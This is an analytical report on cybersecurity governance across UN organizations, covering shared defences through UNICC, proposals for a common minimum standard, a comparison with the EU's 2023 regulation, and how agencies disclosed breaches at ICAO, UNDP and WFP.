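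An organization that buys either kind of service still needs someone on staff who understands its work. An outside analyst may see a server sending out large amounts of data at midnight and not know whether it is theft or a scheduled backup. Someone also needs the authority to disconnect the server. If only the head of ICT can approve this and is asleep, analysts monitoring around the clock may detect the theft but be unable to stop it.

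Some organizations kept strategy and oversight in-house and left daily monitoring to an outside provider. A few used more than one centre to keep especially sensitive data separate. This would probably suit an AI inspectorate, which could monitor its inspection files with its own staff and buy a shared service for ordinary email. The arrangement would protect the files only if the two networks were properly separate, because an intruder could otherwise reach the files through email.

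Flores Callejas and colleagues did not recommend one model for every organization. They advised each one to compare costs and benefits, taking into account how complex its systems are, how many critical assets it has and how much data it handles. They thought even a very small centre could help by coordinating ICT staff and outside suppliers.

### What auditors found later

The JIU's staffing figures are from January 2021, and organizations may have hired more people since. Later audits do not update the count, but they give some evidence about how well particular controls work.

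The UN's internal auditors, the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), examined cybersecurity at the office that invests the UN staff pension fund's money. The public entry for the *Audit of cybersecurity preparedness in the Office of Investment Management*, which has a 2024 report number, lists seven important recommendations and no critical ones. It lists none as implemented, but the entry may be out of date. The report is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the problems concerned staff, equipment or something else.

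The Board of Auditors' more informative summary covers 18 UN entities in 2023, though not WHO, the IAEA or other agencies that report to their own governing bodies. At the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the auditors found weak control over what each user could do in Quantum, its new administrative software. They also found weaknesses in the separation of duties, which stops one person from, for example, both adding a supplier and approving a payment to it. The auditors warned of error and fraud, but an intruder who stole the password of a user with too many rights could exploit the same weakness. UNDP already had dedicated security staff in 2021, so such staff evidently do not ensure that basic controls work.

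The Secretariat also had dedicated staff, but the Board of Auditors found 950 Microsoft 365 accounts there that it should have closed because nobody had used them for more than 90 days. The auditors treated these accounts, along with 1,840 unused licences, mainly as a waste of money. Abandoned accounts are also a security problem, because their owners are unlikely to notice when someone else logs in.

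Closing unused accounts takes little money or expertise. The auditors recommended that the Secretariat's central ICT office improve its monitoring and its reminders to departments about managing their accounts. Departments can ignore reminders, so the ICT office could instead lock accounts automatically after 90 days, although this would sometimes inconvenience people returning from long leave.

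## Who is responsible for defending the system as a whole

No single body is responsible for defending the UN system. Each organization defends itself, their security chiefs advise one another, and UNICC sells services to organizations that want them. How much this matters depends on how far one organization's weakness endangers the others.

### The weakest-link argument

Flores Callejas and colleagues found that UN officials generally accepted the idea that the system is only as strong as its weakest link. The reasoning has four steps:

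1. The organizations are connected to one another.
2. An intruder who gets into one of them can move to another.
3. A weak defence in one organization therefore endangers all of them.
4. Every organization should therefore meet a common minimum.

The organizations are connected to different degrees. Some share servers or run joint programmes, while others share only a building, which gives an intruder no path between them if each has its own network. The inspectors did not publish a map of the connections, and probably no one has a complete one.

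Whether an intruder can move from one organization to another depends on how the two are connected. A shared server or an account that works in both makes it fairly easy. Trust between colleagues can also be enough, even if the networks have no link. An intruder who takes over a WHO mailbox can send an infected file to someone at UNICEF from a genuine WHO address.

In a paper asking governments for money, UNICC (2024) reported coordinated attacks on several UN entities at once. This suggests that attackers see the organizations as a group. It is weaker evidence that intruders move from one organization to another, because a coordinated attack can consist of sending the same email to ten agencies.

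One weak organization endangers all the others only to a degree. UNICC made a stronger claim, that without a common baseline the risk of a breach would stay as high in the best-equipped organizations as in the least equipped.

A hypothetical case shows when UNICC's claim would be right. A well-defended agency has a 2% chance each year that an intruder breaks in directly. It is linked to a weak agency, where the chance is 30%. If an intruder in the weak agency has a 10% chance of getting across, the link adds about three percentage points and raises the well-defended agency's total risk to about 5%. That is more than double its risk without the link, but still only a sixth of the weak agency's. If it were linked to ten such agencies, and intrusions into them were independent of one another, its risk would be about 28%, close to the 30% each of them faces, and UNICC's claim would be nearly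 correct.

The well-defended agency can also reduce this risk on its own by restricting the link. If only one intruder in a hundred gets across, a single weak neighbour raises the agency's risk from 2% to just 2.3%. But restricting the link is not always practical, for example when both agencies run their payroll on the same system.

The case for a common minimum is that each agency pays for its own security, while other agencies share the benefit. Suppose better monitoring would cost a weak agency $100,000 a year, and would save that agency $60,000 a year in expected losses and ten neighbours $10,000 each. The monitoring is worth buying for the system as a whole, because it saves $160,000 in total. But the agency itself would lose $40,000 a year, so it probably won't buy it. A binding minimum would solve this, and so would having the neighbours or outside donors pay part of the bill. The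 argument therefore supports shared funding as much as it supports a rule.

### Whether the organizations differ too much

Opponents of common standards have mostly argued that the organizations are too different. The IAEA holds confidential information about states' nuclear material, while the Universal Postal Union coordinates international mail. Opponents say a standard strict enough for the IAEA would waste the postal union's money, and one that suited the postal union would leave the IAEA poorly protected.

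This is a good objection to giving every organization the same level of protection, but a much weaker objection to setting a minimum. Both organizations should ask for a second proof of identity at login, install security updates promptly, close unused accounts and know whom to call during an attack. The IAEA would then add whatever its own risks required. Flores Callejas and colleagues also favoured a minimum, but warned that harmonizing everything might be overambitious.

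They also noticed that the organizations with the most advanced defences were the most supportive of such efforts, as we would expect from the example above. Well-defended organizations would benefit from their neighbours' improvements and would spend little themselves, since they already meet any likely minimum. The costs would fall on the organizations with the least money and staff, so a minimum without funding could lead some of them to report compliance they have not achieved.

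### Who advises, who delivers and who decides

The main forum for the security chiefs was the Information Security Special Interest Group, which CEB's network of ICT heads set up in 2011. According to CEB's *Cybersecurity Community of Practice* page, the group took that name in October 2024 and meets once a year. CEB's *Cybersecurity Community of Practice (CCOP) Terms of Reference* (2025) explain that the new name was meant to better reflect the group's focus.

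At the time of the JIU review, the group's members ranged from junior professionals to heads of departments. Many could not commit their organizations to anything. They exchanged advice at meetings and through an instant messaging channel, and volunteers led working groups on particular topics. About two thirds of the organizations considered the group effective at promoting cooperation, but only a third thought it was effective at getting more senior officials to act.

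The group reports to the Digital and Technology Network, made up of the heads of ICT, who pass recommendations to the High-level Committee on Management, a CEB committee of senior managers. So the security chiefs depend on the heads of ICT to pass on their concerns, as most of them do inside their own organizations. The inspectors found that specific cybersecurity recommendations rarely reached the senior committee.

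One remedy would have been to let the security chiefs report directly to that committee. The inspectors did not press for this, and it had little support, partly because CEB already had many networks and task forces.

UNICC has the staff to build and run shared defences, but it takes its instructions from a Management Committee of its partner organizations, which had 41 members in 2021. The security chiefs have no authority over what UNICC builds, and it cannot require any organization to use particular defences.

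Relations between the two were also strained. UNICC attended the security chiefs' meetings as an observer, without a vote or the right to propose topics. It told the inspectors that it had effectively been refused the chance to present its services there or ask for feedback on them. Some members apparently saw it as a vendor. That concern has some merit, because a supplier that helps to set a standard may favour one that its own products meet. But the security chiefs, who knew what the organizations needed, were left with no regular way to commission UNICC to build it.

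UNICC started an annual security conference in 2019, mainly for its clients. Flores Callejas and colleagues reported that it was popular. But they worried that it duplicated the security chiefs' group and that non-client organizations could miss useful discussions.

The UN has a central authority for physical security, the Department of Safety and Security. The General Assembly gave it a system-wide mandate to set policy for protecting staff and premises, but the mandate does not mention cybersecurity. Common rules determine who is responsible for what if gunmen threaten a compound that several UN agencies share, but each agency decides for itself what to do if an intruder threatens a server they share. UNICC helps the agencies that have bought the relevant service.

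### Earlier attempts at a common defence

The UN has discussed this problem for more than 30 years. It published security guidelines for its organizations in 1992, and in 2021 the inspectors thought much of the guidelines' content was still relevant. Later efforts to build something shared mostly failed.

Around 2013, the heads of ICT drew up a road map for a UN computer incident response team, a group of specialists who would help any organization under attack. The organizations could not agree on how to fund it. In 2014 a CEB coordination plan again encouraged the heads of organizations to create such a team. No organization mentioned the plan to the inspectors during their review six years later.

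The 2017 records of the heads of ICT include a request for a system-wide cybersecurity strategy, but nobody seems to have taken concrete steps toward one. Several organizations asked for one again during the JIU review. They wanted the agencies to own the strategy jointly, with minimum criteria binding on all of them.

The most detailed attempt was a yearly survey of how mature each organization's defences were. About 20 organizations took part in two pilot rounds in 2018 and 2019. The results would have given the system an internal benchmark and a better idea of its overall exposure. But senior managers did not support continuing the survey. They argued that the organizations were too different for a collective assessment to be much use, and they were reluctant to share their own assessments outside their organizations, even in aggregate.

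The worry about disclosure is reasonable, since a list of weak organizations would be very useful to an attacker, but a combined total for 20 organizations reveals little about any one of them. Managers may also have feared that a poor result would reflect badly on them. Flores Callejas and colleagues raised a different problem, citing Gartner: comparing organizations shows which is more mature but not whether any of them is well protected, so the one ranked first among 20 could still be easy to break into.

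The security chiefs later returned to the idea of a shared security operations centre, but they had to settle how to divide the cost and what to do about organizations that already had a centre. They also had to decide whom the centre would help first, which each agency would want to know before it agreed to pay. If an attack hit 15 agencies at once and the centre had enough analysts for four, it could start with the agencies that paid most, those with the most sensitive data or those that called first.

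Even joint purchasing made little progress. Many organizations hired the same companies for the same kind of work, such as audits or risk assessments, but each vetted and paid them separately. Twenty organizations had signed an agreement to recognize one another's procurement procedures, yet only a handful reported using such arrangements for cybersecurity. Different procurement rules were part of the reason, and the inspectors also blamed a culture of strict organizational control.

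Joint purchasing needs no new institution and reveals no weaknesses, so its failure suggests that secrecy is not the main obstacle to cooperation. The organizations usually agreed on the aim but stopped when one of them had to pay first or give up some control. Some interviewees thought the pandemic had made managers more receptive.

### How UNICC pays for its services

UNICC has come closest to providing a common defence. In January 2021 it offered 13 cybersecurity services, and 20 of the JIU's 28 participating organizations had used at least one. The UN Secretariat was not among them. Most of the services had far fewer than 20 clients. Only five participating organizations, for example, had used the security operations centre. Cybersecurity made up only 6.1% of UNICC's funding.

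UNICC works on cost recovery, so its clients must together pay the full cost of each service. It makes no profit and has no research budget of its own. Some clients have to fund a new service before UNICC can build it. All subscribers then share the cost, so the fee falls as more join.

Suppose a service costs $600,000 a year.

| Number of clients | Yearly fee for each |
|---|---|
| 3 | $200,000 |
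| 6 | $100,000 |
| 10 | $60,000 |
| 12 | $50,000 |

Three large agencies start the service and pay $200,000 each. A smaller agency that can afford only $60,000 cannot join until there are ten clients. If nine smaller agencies are in this position, none of them joins. All 12 agencies would be better off if they signed up on the same day, since each would pay only $50,000. But each has its own budget cycle and governing body, and the first to sign risks that the others will not follow.

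Donors could solve this quite cheaply. If UNICC set the fee at $60,000 from the start and only five agencies joined in the first year, they would pay $300,000 and a donor would cover the other $300,000. Once ten agencies had joined, their fees would cover the full cost. In practice, the cost would rise somewhat with the number of clients, because more networks produce more alerts for analysts to read, so the fee would fall more slowly than in the table.

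Cost recovery also gives wealthier organizations more influence over what UNICC builds. Its Management Committee approves new services, and in 2020 UNICC set up an informal advisory group of UNDP, UNHCR and the Food and Agriculture Organization, the three organizations that paid most for its cybersecurity services. Small agencies may need quite different services. For example, a large agency with its own analysts might want specialized threat intelligence, while a small one might just need someone to install its updates.

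The model does have advantages. Clients can see fairly directly what they are paying for, and UNICC has little reason to build services that nobody wants.

Clients ranged from very satisfied to very dissatisfied with the services. Some said private companies offered better expertise for less money, or that UNICC's prices were hard to understand. UNICC acknowledged that it could not compete with the private sector. Other clients reported that its expertise had improved greatly in recent years. The inspectors found no clear pattern among the organizations that were critical, and suggested an independent assessment.

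These doubts are relevant to a proposal to make UNICC's services compulsory. Compulsion would bring in all the clients at once and lower the fees. But UNICC would also have less reason to improve, and organizations that already had something better would have to pay twice or switch to a worse service. Flores Callejas and colleagues rejected the idea. I think they were right, but their reasons do not count against a compulsory minimum that each organization could meet with any supplier.

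UNICC has probably grown considerably since then. When it announced its Cybersecurity Fund, UNICC (2024) reported more than two dozen cybersecurity services, over 60 UN clients and more than 200 cybersecurity practitioners. In 2021 it had counted 45 past and current clients, including some outside the UN system, though the two counts may define a client differently. UNICC acknowledged that a significant portion of UN entities still did not receive its threat intelligence, and named cost as one of the main reasons.

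### What the organizations did with the recommendations

The organizations replied to the JIU review through CEB in June 2022 (United Nations, 2022). They welcomed the review, supported its recommendations and appreciated its endorsement of a shared basic level of protection.

Such support commits the organizations to very little. In the United Nations' *Review of consideration of and action taken on the reports and recommendations* (2025), they pointed out that "support" in these comments does not mean acceptance. Each organization tells the JIU separately whether it accepts a recommendation. They also noted that recommendations that need action across the whole system tend to stay "under consideration" or "in progress" for a long time.

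The inspectors asked each executive head to write a report on cybersecurity by the end of 2022 and each governing body to respond with guidance. The organizations replied that some already reported regularly to their governing bodies or audit committees, and that this might be enough. They also warned that public reports must not contain anything an attacker could use, and that stronger defences would need more money. ITU was one of the organizations that accepted both recommendations, but in November 2021 its *JIU Reports on United Nations system-wide issues for 2020-2021* (2021) listed work on them as not started and planned for 2022 onward. It is unclear how many organizations wrote a new report, or whether any governing body changed its policy or budget because of one.

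The inspectors had also asked the Secretary-General to report on bringing physical security and cybersecurity closer together. The Secretariat replied that it had already begun to do this. Its safety department had joined a new network for responding to hybrid attacks, which use digital or physical means against computer systems and put staff or premises in danger. But its ICT office would lead on cybersecurity, and the safety department would handle only the physical side. Some organizations also insisted that physical security units must not absorb cybersecurity. Responsibilities therefore stayed much as they were, and it is unclear whether the Secretary-General ever presented the report to the Assembly.

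### The trust fund

The recommendation to create a trust fund had the most visible result. UNICC opened a separate account for contributions in 2022, as the inspectors had asked, but did not launch the fund publicly until April 2024. The ambassadors of Switzerland, Luxembourg, Spain and India spoke at the launch in Geneva.

The General Assembly was supposed to take note of the fund and invite contributions by its seventy-seventh session. It adopted a resolution on the review in December 2023, a few months late. In the passage that UNICC quotes, the Assembly noted the review with appreciation, asked the Secretary-General to carry out the relevant recommendations and invited the heads of other organizations to do the same. That passage does not directly invite donors to contribute.

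UNICC hoped to raise $30 million in the first two years. In July 2024, it announced Luxembourg as the first donor, with a pledge of €2.5 million for 2024 to 2028 (UNICC, 2024). That was worth about $2.7 million at the time, or 9% of the target. If Luxembourg pays in equal instalments, the fund receives €500,000 a year, slightly less than the price of the $600,000 service in the example above. UNICC does not seem to have announced a second donor, although others may have contributed without publicity.

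Even on this scale, the fund could help one or two services through the period when they have too few clients. But it is far too small for the larger projects UNICC had in mind. These included threat intelligence for every UN organization, research into new threats, and a system-wide incident response team that the organizations had failed to fund a decade earlier.

The donors' reluctance is unsurprising. Governments can announce how many children a vaccination campaign protected, but they have no similar result to announce when their cybersecurity spending prevents an attack. Many governments were also struggling with their own budgets, and those that already pay dues to a UN agency may reasonably expect it to pay for its own security.

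Flores Callejas and colleagues hoped that the fund would also connect the security chiefs with UNICC. They wanted the relevant CEB bodies to help shape what it paid for and warned against repeating the biases of UNICC's existing committee. Some organizations asked for a say, through the network of ICT heads, before the proposal was final. UNICC's 2024 plan instead puts the fund under a committee of donors and representatives from UNICC's own governing structure, including the chair of its Management Committee. It would consult UN organizations about their needs every two years, again through the Management Committee. The plan gives the security chiefs' group no formal role, so the fund does little to close the gap that the inspectors considered so harmful.

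### Whether a common minimum exists

The organizations now have some form of written minimum standard for cybersecurity. CEB (2025), a summary of a meeting of the ICT heads, lists "a revised Cybersecurity Minimum Baseline" among recent advances, along with guidance on securing shared services.

UNICC, however, had written in April 2024 that the system lacked a baseline level of security across all its entities. Both statements can be true, because agreeing on a list of controls is much easier than getting every organization to implement them. The ICT heads can recommend a baseline, but neither they nor CEB can force an organization to adopt it. The General Assembly cannot force the specialized agencies either, since each has its own founding treaty.

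The next baseline may cover artificial intelligence. According to CEB's *DTN Session Report* (2026), the ICT heads set three immediate priorities at their spring 2026 session in Valencia, including a shared UN-wide AI baseline and stronger governance and cybersecurity for the AI tools that UN organizations adopt.

### How the European Union made its minimum binding

The European Union (EU) had a similar problem. Its institutions and agencies also differ greatly in size and purpose, and many are closely connected. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's finances, examined their cybersecurity in 2022. According to IICB's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the auditors concluded that the bodies were not prepared well enough for the threats they faced. Spending varied widely, and some smaller bodies had no cybersecurity experts.

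The EU responded with a regulation, *Measures for a high common level of cybersecurity* (2023). The European Parliament approved it by 557 votes to 0, with 27 abstentions (European Parliament, *High common level of cybersecurity at the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies*, 2023). It took effect in January 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/2841* page.

Every EU body had to meet four deadlines:

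- By 8 April 2025, it had to set up a framework for managing cybersecurity risks, including who is responsible for what.
- By 8 July 2025, it had to assess how mature its defences were.
- By 8 September 2025, it had to take appropriate measures against the risks it had found.
- By 8 January 2026, it had to approve a cybersecurity plan.

The maturity assessment is essentially the exercise that senior UN managers had refused to continue. EU bodies must repeat the assessment at least every two years, and the next one is due by July 2027. The regulation's spending target is only indicative, so a body can miss it without breaking the law.

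The Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board (IICB) supervises all this. It also gives strategic direction to CERT-EU, the EU bodies' shared cybersecurity service, and approves its yearly work programme. The UN has no such link between its security chiefs and UNICC. CERT-EU sends out threat alerts, helps with assessments and offers services such as penetration testing. In some of its newer projects, a well-equipped EU body provides a service to weaker ones. More than 70 EU bodies can also hire private security companies through a joint contract that the European Commission signed in May 2025.

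The board reported that the bodies had met all three deadlines in 2025. This is encouraging, but the board was judging a process it runs itself, and it had not asked for specific reports on the September deadline, the only one that required protective measures. A body can also complete an assessment on time and still have poor defences. Significant incidents fell in 2025, to eight by early November, but the numbers are too small to conclude that the law worked, and CERT-EU sent a record number of threat alerts in the same period.

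The experience also partly supports those in the UN who thought the organizations were too different to compare. The EU bodies used a single maturity model, the Essential Eight, which Australia's cybersecurity agency developed around eight basic protections. Many had trouble fitting it to their systems, and some already used other models. The board asked a technical group to propose a more flexible way of measuring maturity, but the bodies still had to measure it. The UN could have done the same with its surveys after 2019.

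The law did not solve the shortage of staff and money either. An earlier EU assessment concluded that the institutions would need about 75% more cybersecurity staff by 2027. The board admitted that this might be hard in the short term and that sharing services could make up for only part of the gap. In 2025, CERT-EU was still testing security monitoring outside office hours, whereas UNICC's centre already operated around the clock.

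The UN cannot simply copy the regulation, because it has no legislature that can bind all its organizations. Member states could get a similar result by adopting the same minimum in each governing body. This would be slow, and the health ministry officials who represent a country at WHO may not see cybersecurity as their concern. A quicker option would be to make the minimum a condition of connecting to shared systems. An agency that wanted to use a common payroll platform, for example, would first have to show that its staff log in with a second proof of identity. This would cover only the organizations that share systems, but the weakest-link argument applies most clearly to them.

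An AI inspectorate would start from an easier position than the UN or the EU, because governments could write security obligations into its founding agreement before it had any old systems or habits to protect. They could also keep its inspection files off shared UN platforms, so its security would depend less on whether other agencies met the minimum.

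## What organizations tell each other, and others, about breaches

Incident sharing means passing on information about a security breach. The term covers four acts, and an organization can do any one without the others. Suppose an intruder copies the files of 5,000 job applicants from a UN agency.

- The agency can send technical traces, such as the address of a server the intruder used, to peer organizations so that they can look for the same intruder. But the peers may work out that the agency had a breach, and an intruder who hears of the exchange can switch to another server.
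- It can report to its governing body. Member states can then ask what went wrong and decide whether to pay for better defences. But dozens of governments learn about a weakness, possibly including the one that sent the intruder.
- It can tell the applicants, who can then watch for fraudulent messages that mention their real job history. With 5,000 recipients, the news will probably reach the press.
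- It can disclose the breach publicly. This reaches people for whom the agency has no current address, and lets donors and journalists ask questions. It may also damage the agency's reputation and attract other attackers.

These audiences need different information. Peer organizations don't need to know the applicants' names, or even which agency was breached. The applicants need to know which of their data the intruder took, but not how the intruder got in, so a good reason to withhold technical details from the public doesn't justify leaving the applicants uninformed.

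### What organizations told the inspectors

Only 11 of the 27 organizations in the JIU review reported a major attack that had affected their operations, and some others did not report attacks that were already public knowledge. Organizations rated nearly all the harm from past incidents as minor or insignificant. They reported the most harm from data leaks, followed by political and reputational damage, such as interference in negotiations between governments. One or two organizations rated the harm in these areas as major. Thefts of money involved only small amounts.

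A member state that wanted to keep the budget down could argue from these answers as follows:

1. UN organizations block thousands of attempted attacks a month.
2. They report little harm from the attacks that succeed.
3. The danger is therefore small, and existing defences are good enough.

Flores Callejas and colleagues rejected this conclusion. They thought the second step was unreliable, because skilled intruders hide their presence and officials have reasons to play down the breaches they do find. The small financial losses also left out much of the cost, including staff time spent on investigations, consultants' fees and work lost during outages.

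The conclusion would not follow even if every organization reported accurately, because a quiet period is weak evidence about rare but severe attacks. Suppose each of the 27 organizations has a 2% chance of a severe intrusion each year. Any one of them has a 90% chance of getting through five years without one, so it can learn little from its own clean record. The chance that all 27 get through five years without one is only about 7%, assuming the intrusions are independent. A shared record would be much better evidence, but only if it were fairly complete. If organizations miss or conceal half of the severe intrusions, the chance that the record shows none rises to about 26%.

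The inspectors also expected more attacks by criminals who steal data and demand money for it. Such criminals had mostly spared UN organizations by 2021, but one group stole data from UNDP in 2024.

The inspectors are right that low reported harm does not prove that organizations are safe, but this does not mean there is great hidden damage. An organization would probably notice if $5 million disappeared from its accounts or its payroll system failed for a week, so the low figures are more reassuring about theft and disruption than about spying.

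### Technical traces and the 2020 resolution

Most organizations in the JIU review were open to closer cooperation on threat intelligence. In October 2020, UNICC's Management Committee held a special session on cybersecurity and approved a resolution asking all partner organizations and clients to send UNICC their threat intelligence and information about security incidents, under their own names or anonymously. UNICC's analysts would study it and share the results with the wider UN system.

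The resolution was only a request. The inspectors welcomed it but reported in 2021 that not all organizations had put it into practice. They did not say how many had, and the current number is unclear. The many UN entities that do not receive UNICC's threat intelligence are unlikely to contribute regularly.

Organizations may hold back information about breaches partly because the one that shares does the work while others get most of the benefit. An analyst might spend three hours removing names from a set of traces before sending it to UNICC. If this helps another agency find the same intruder a month earlier, the analyst's own agency gains little unless the two networks are linked. Subscribers that contribute nothing may still benefit from what others send. UNICC could encourage contributions by charging contributors a lower fee, but it would then have to recover the money from other clients.

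UNICC can also see incidents directly on the networks it monitors, but few of the JIU's participating organizations had used that service by 2021.

Some organizations also wanted to exchange accounts of how they had responded to attacks and recovered from them, but others objected on grounds of confidentiality. Their reluctance makes sense, because these accounts can expose serious weaknesses in the organization itself, whereas technical traces mainly describe the attacker. An agency might have to admit, for example, that it took nine days to restore its payroll because nobody had tested the backups. Colleagues could probably learn more from this than from a server address that the attacker will soon abandon.

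### When to tell the governing body

Only a minority of organizations reported regularly to their governing bodies on cybersecurity. Some included it in budget and performance reports, some wrote separate progress reports on request, and others left the subject to their auditors.

After a breach, most organizations decided case by case whether to inform their governing bodies, and few had a written procedure. Those that had experienced a major attack considered how severe it was, whether it affected operations or negotiations between governments, and whether it was likely to become public.

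The likelihood of publicity is a poor criterion for deciding which breaches to report to a governing body. The governing body will probably hear about a public breach anyway, but it can learn of a secret one only from management. An organization that gives this criterion much weight will tend not to report the breaches that its governing body can't discover otherwise.

Timing is also difficult. Security experts told the inspectors that an organization should inform its governing body of a breach once it understands the problem but before it has fully resolved it. An immediate report could compromise the response, but waiting until everything is fixed may make member states doubt that managers were willing to be open about the breach.

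The inspectors advised organizations to settle the criteria and steps for reporting breaches in advance, so that officials don't have to improvise them under political pressure. They also suggested that governing bodies discuss their own rules for handling these reports. A rule might require management to inform the chair within three days of any breach that exposes the data of more than 1,000 people, and all members within 30 days. Telling the chair first would reduce the risk of alerting a member state that was behind the intrusion, but some risk would remain because the chair also represents a government.

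### ICAO in 2016 and the UN's offices in 2019

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) suffered a serious intrusion in November 2016 and learned of it from an analyst at Lockheed Martin, a US aerospace company. The public learned of it in February 2019, when the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported on internal documents. According to CBC, the intruders could have obtained the passwords of more than 2,000 users and reached staff files and medical records. ICAO said the reporting contained exaggerations and that it had greatly improved its security since the attack.

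Flores Callejas and colleagues named ICAO as an example of an organization that had to strengthen its defences quickly after large or highly visible attacks. ICAO was also one of six organizations that had drawn up a road map for better security or were working on one. But it may have started the work well before the CBC report, so publicity did not necessarily cause the improvement.

The intrusion at the UN's offices in Geneva and Vienna began no later than July 2019, and the UN detected it in August. An internal report dated 20 September listed 42 compromised servers and another 25 suspicious ones, according to *Leaked report shows United Nations suffered sophisticated hack*, an Associated Press story carried by PBS. Three of the compromised servers belonged to the UN human rights office, which collects sensitive information about government abuses.

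The public learned of the attack only through a leak. According to RFE/RL's *UN Confirms Cyberattack At Geneva, Vienna Offices In 2019* (2020), the UN confirmed the attack on 29 January 2020, the day the news organization The New Humanitarian reported on the leaked document. By then the UN had known about the intrusion for about five months. It is unclear whether the UN had sent technical traces to other agencies in time for them to search their own networks.

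UN officials gave different accounts of the damage. Stéphane Dujarric, the UN spokesman, called the attack serious and apparently well resourced, and said it had compromised core parts of the infrastructure in Geneva and Vienna. The human rights office said its affected servers held no sensitive or confidential data, although the intruders had reached a directory of staff user IDs. CGTN's *UN says offices in Geneva, Vienna targeted by 'well-resourced' cyber attack* (2020) quotes both statements. An unnamed UN official told the Associated Press that the extent of the damage was still unclear.

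These statements may be consistent. The human rights office was describing its own three servers, and it could know what they held without knowing what the intruders had done there. RFE/RL also reported a broader UN assurance that the intruders had obtained no sensitive information. That assurance is harder to accept because the intruders had erased the records that would have shown what they read or copied.

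Ian Richards, president of the UN Staff Council, complained that intruders could have taken a lot of staff data and that staff did not know what had been taken. He asked whether staff should start keeping their information elsewhere. Those potentially affected included people investigating abuses in Syria and staff who interview witnesses.

The human rights office seemed to have a different concern, that news of the attack would discourage people from reporting abuses, according to paNOW, a Canadian news site that carried a later version of the Associated Press story. This is one of the better arguments for secrecy, since a frightened witness may never come forward. But witnesses who have already given their names need to know if a government may have obtained those names, and the office could warn them privately.

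The UN repaired its systems before the leak. Technicians in Geneva worked through at least two weekends to cut the data centre off from the internet, change passwords and check that the systems were clean. They had to rebuild 20 machines.

### UNDP in 2024 and ICAO in 2025

On 27 March 2024, UNDP received a warning that an extortionist had stolen data about its staff and procurement. The attack had targeted computer systems at UN City in Copenhagen, a complex that several UN organizations share. UNDP isolated the affected server and published a statement on 16 April, 20 days after the warning. It said it was in contact with the people affected so that they could protect themselves, and was informing partners across the UN system.

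UNDP therefore carried out at least two of the four acts within three weeks and began a third by alerting its partners. Its public statement did not make clear whether the partners received usable technical traces or only news of the attack.

ICAO had another breach in January 2025. On 6 January it announced that it was investigating reports of a possible incident. It soon confirmed that the incident involved about 42,000 records from its recruitment database, which applicants had submitted between April 2016 and July 2024. The data included names, email addresses, dates of birth and employment histories, but no passwords or passport details. ICAO later put the number of people affected at 11,929 and began contacting them. It also said it had added security measures.

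This case shows a drawback of early disclosure. The first figure was about three and a half times the number of people affected, so some applicants probably worried for no reason. But ICAO was able to correct the number within days, and the people whose data were at risk got an early warning. Waiting for an exact count would have left them unaware of the risk for longer.

In both cases, as at ICAO in 2016, the organization learned of the breach from outside. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show how useful sharing technical traces can be. The first person to notice an intrusion may be an analyst elsewhere who recognizes stolen files or the attacker's server.

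### The Gaza registration data in 2026

On 14 May 2026, intruders accessed names, identification numbers, phone numbers and locations in an application that Palestinians in Gaza use to register for food and cash assistance from the World Food Programme (WFP). WFP said the breach affected about 600,000 households, according to SC Media's *World Food Programme reports data breach affecting Palestinian beneficiaries*. At three people per household, that would be 1.8 million people.

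WFP told aid recipients on 31 May, through the messaging service Telegram, that unauthorized parties had accessed their data, and announced on 2 June that it had temporarily suspended the application (Antoniuk, *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients*). A spokesperson said that WFP had acted immediately to shut down the platform and strengthen its security. WFP did not publicly explain how the intruders got in or who they might be, and the statements Antoniuk reported do not include the date it detected them.

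*Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (2026), an open letter from the digital rights group Access Now and other organizations and academics, criticized the 17-day delay. The signatories said that the Israeli military uses surveillance data to select targets in the war, and argued that this makes information about where people live especially dangerous. They asked for an independent investigation, an exact count of the people affected and a halt to the application until WFP had assessed the risks.

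An earlier warning could have made people more suspicious of callers claiming to be from WFP, but they could not have changed their identification numbers, and few families in Gaza can choose where to live. A warning would have been most useful in the first days, when an intruder could do the most harm with the information, because the location data become less accurate as people move.

WFP had reason to wait a few days, because it had to close the weakness before drawing attention to it, and a frightening message might have kept hungry people from registering for food. Those reasons are weaker grounds for a delay of 17 days. The EU's data protection law generally gives organizations 72 hours to report a serious breach to the regulator, although UN organizations usually rely on their legal immunities and do not answer to that regulator.

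According to Access Now, WFP said it was unaware of any misuse of the data. This is weak reassurance, for the same reason that the inspectors distrusted the low ratings of harm in 2021. Someone who uses stolen location data to find a person has no reason to tell WFP where the data came from.

Access Now also asked whether WFP needed to collect so much data. The application collects dates of birth, marital status, pregnancies, disabilities and each change of address, among other details. WFP uses these to find the people in greatest need, so collecting less could make its targeting less accurate. But an intruder cannot steal data that an agency never collected or has already deleted, even if nobody detects the breach.

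### The case for secrecy

Organizations told the inspectors that information about threats, incidents and especially their responses could reveal weak points. This is a serious concern until the weakness is fixed. If an agency announces on Monday that intruders used an old server it cannot replace until Friday, other attackers have four days to use the same server. The danger is much smaller after the fix, and it hardly applies to telling people which of their data the intruders took.

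Organizations also fear losing donors' confidence. Suppose an agency expects to lose $1 million in contributions if it discloses a breach, and $5 million if it conceals the breach and the news leaks. Concealment makes financial sense only if the chance of a leak is below 20%. The breaches at ICAO in 2016 and at the UN in 2019 both leaked, but outsiders can't work out from these cases how often concealment fails, because they can't count the breaches that stayed secret.

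Organizations that had been open with their governing bodies about breaches advised others not to be afraid to communicate. They thought the damage to their reputation from staying silent, including lost donor confidence, would be worse than the embarrassment of disclosure. They may have had unusually understanding donors, but they were also the ones with direct experience of disclosing breaches.

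The calculation also leaves out the people whose data the intruders took. An agency can save $1 million by staying silent while aid recipients or job applicants bear the risk. This is a good reason to set a rule for notifying them rather than leave the decision to the managers who would have to explain the breach.

Anonymous reports can partly address the concern about exposure, at least among peers. An agency could send UNICC the address of an attacker's server without revealing that it was the victim. But anonymity is weaker in a group of a few dozen organizations that know one another well. If a trace of the attack includes a file name about refugee registration, the other security chiefs will probably guess where it came from. UNICC could remove such details or combine reports from several agencies, but this takes time, and the traces may be out of date by the time other agencies receive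 them.

UNICC's commercial role might also make some organizations hesitate to report a weakness, because the report gives useful information to a supplier that sells services to fix it. Anonymous submission would help with this too, provided that UNICC itself cannot identify the sender.

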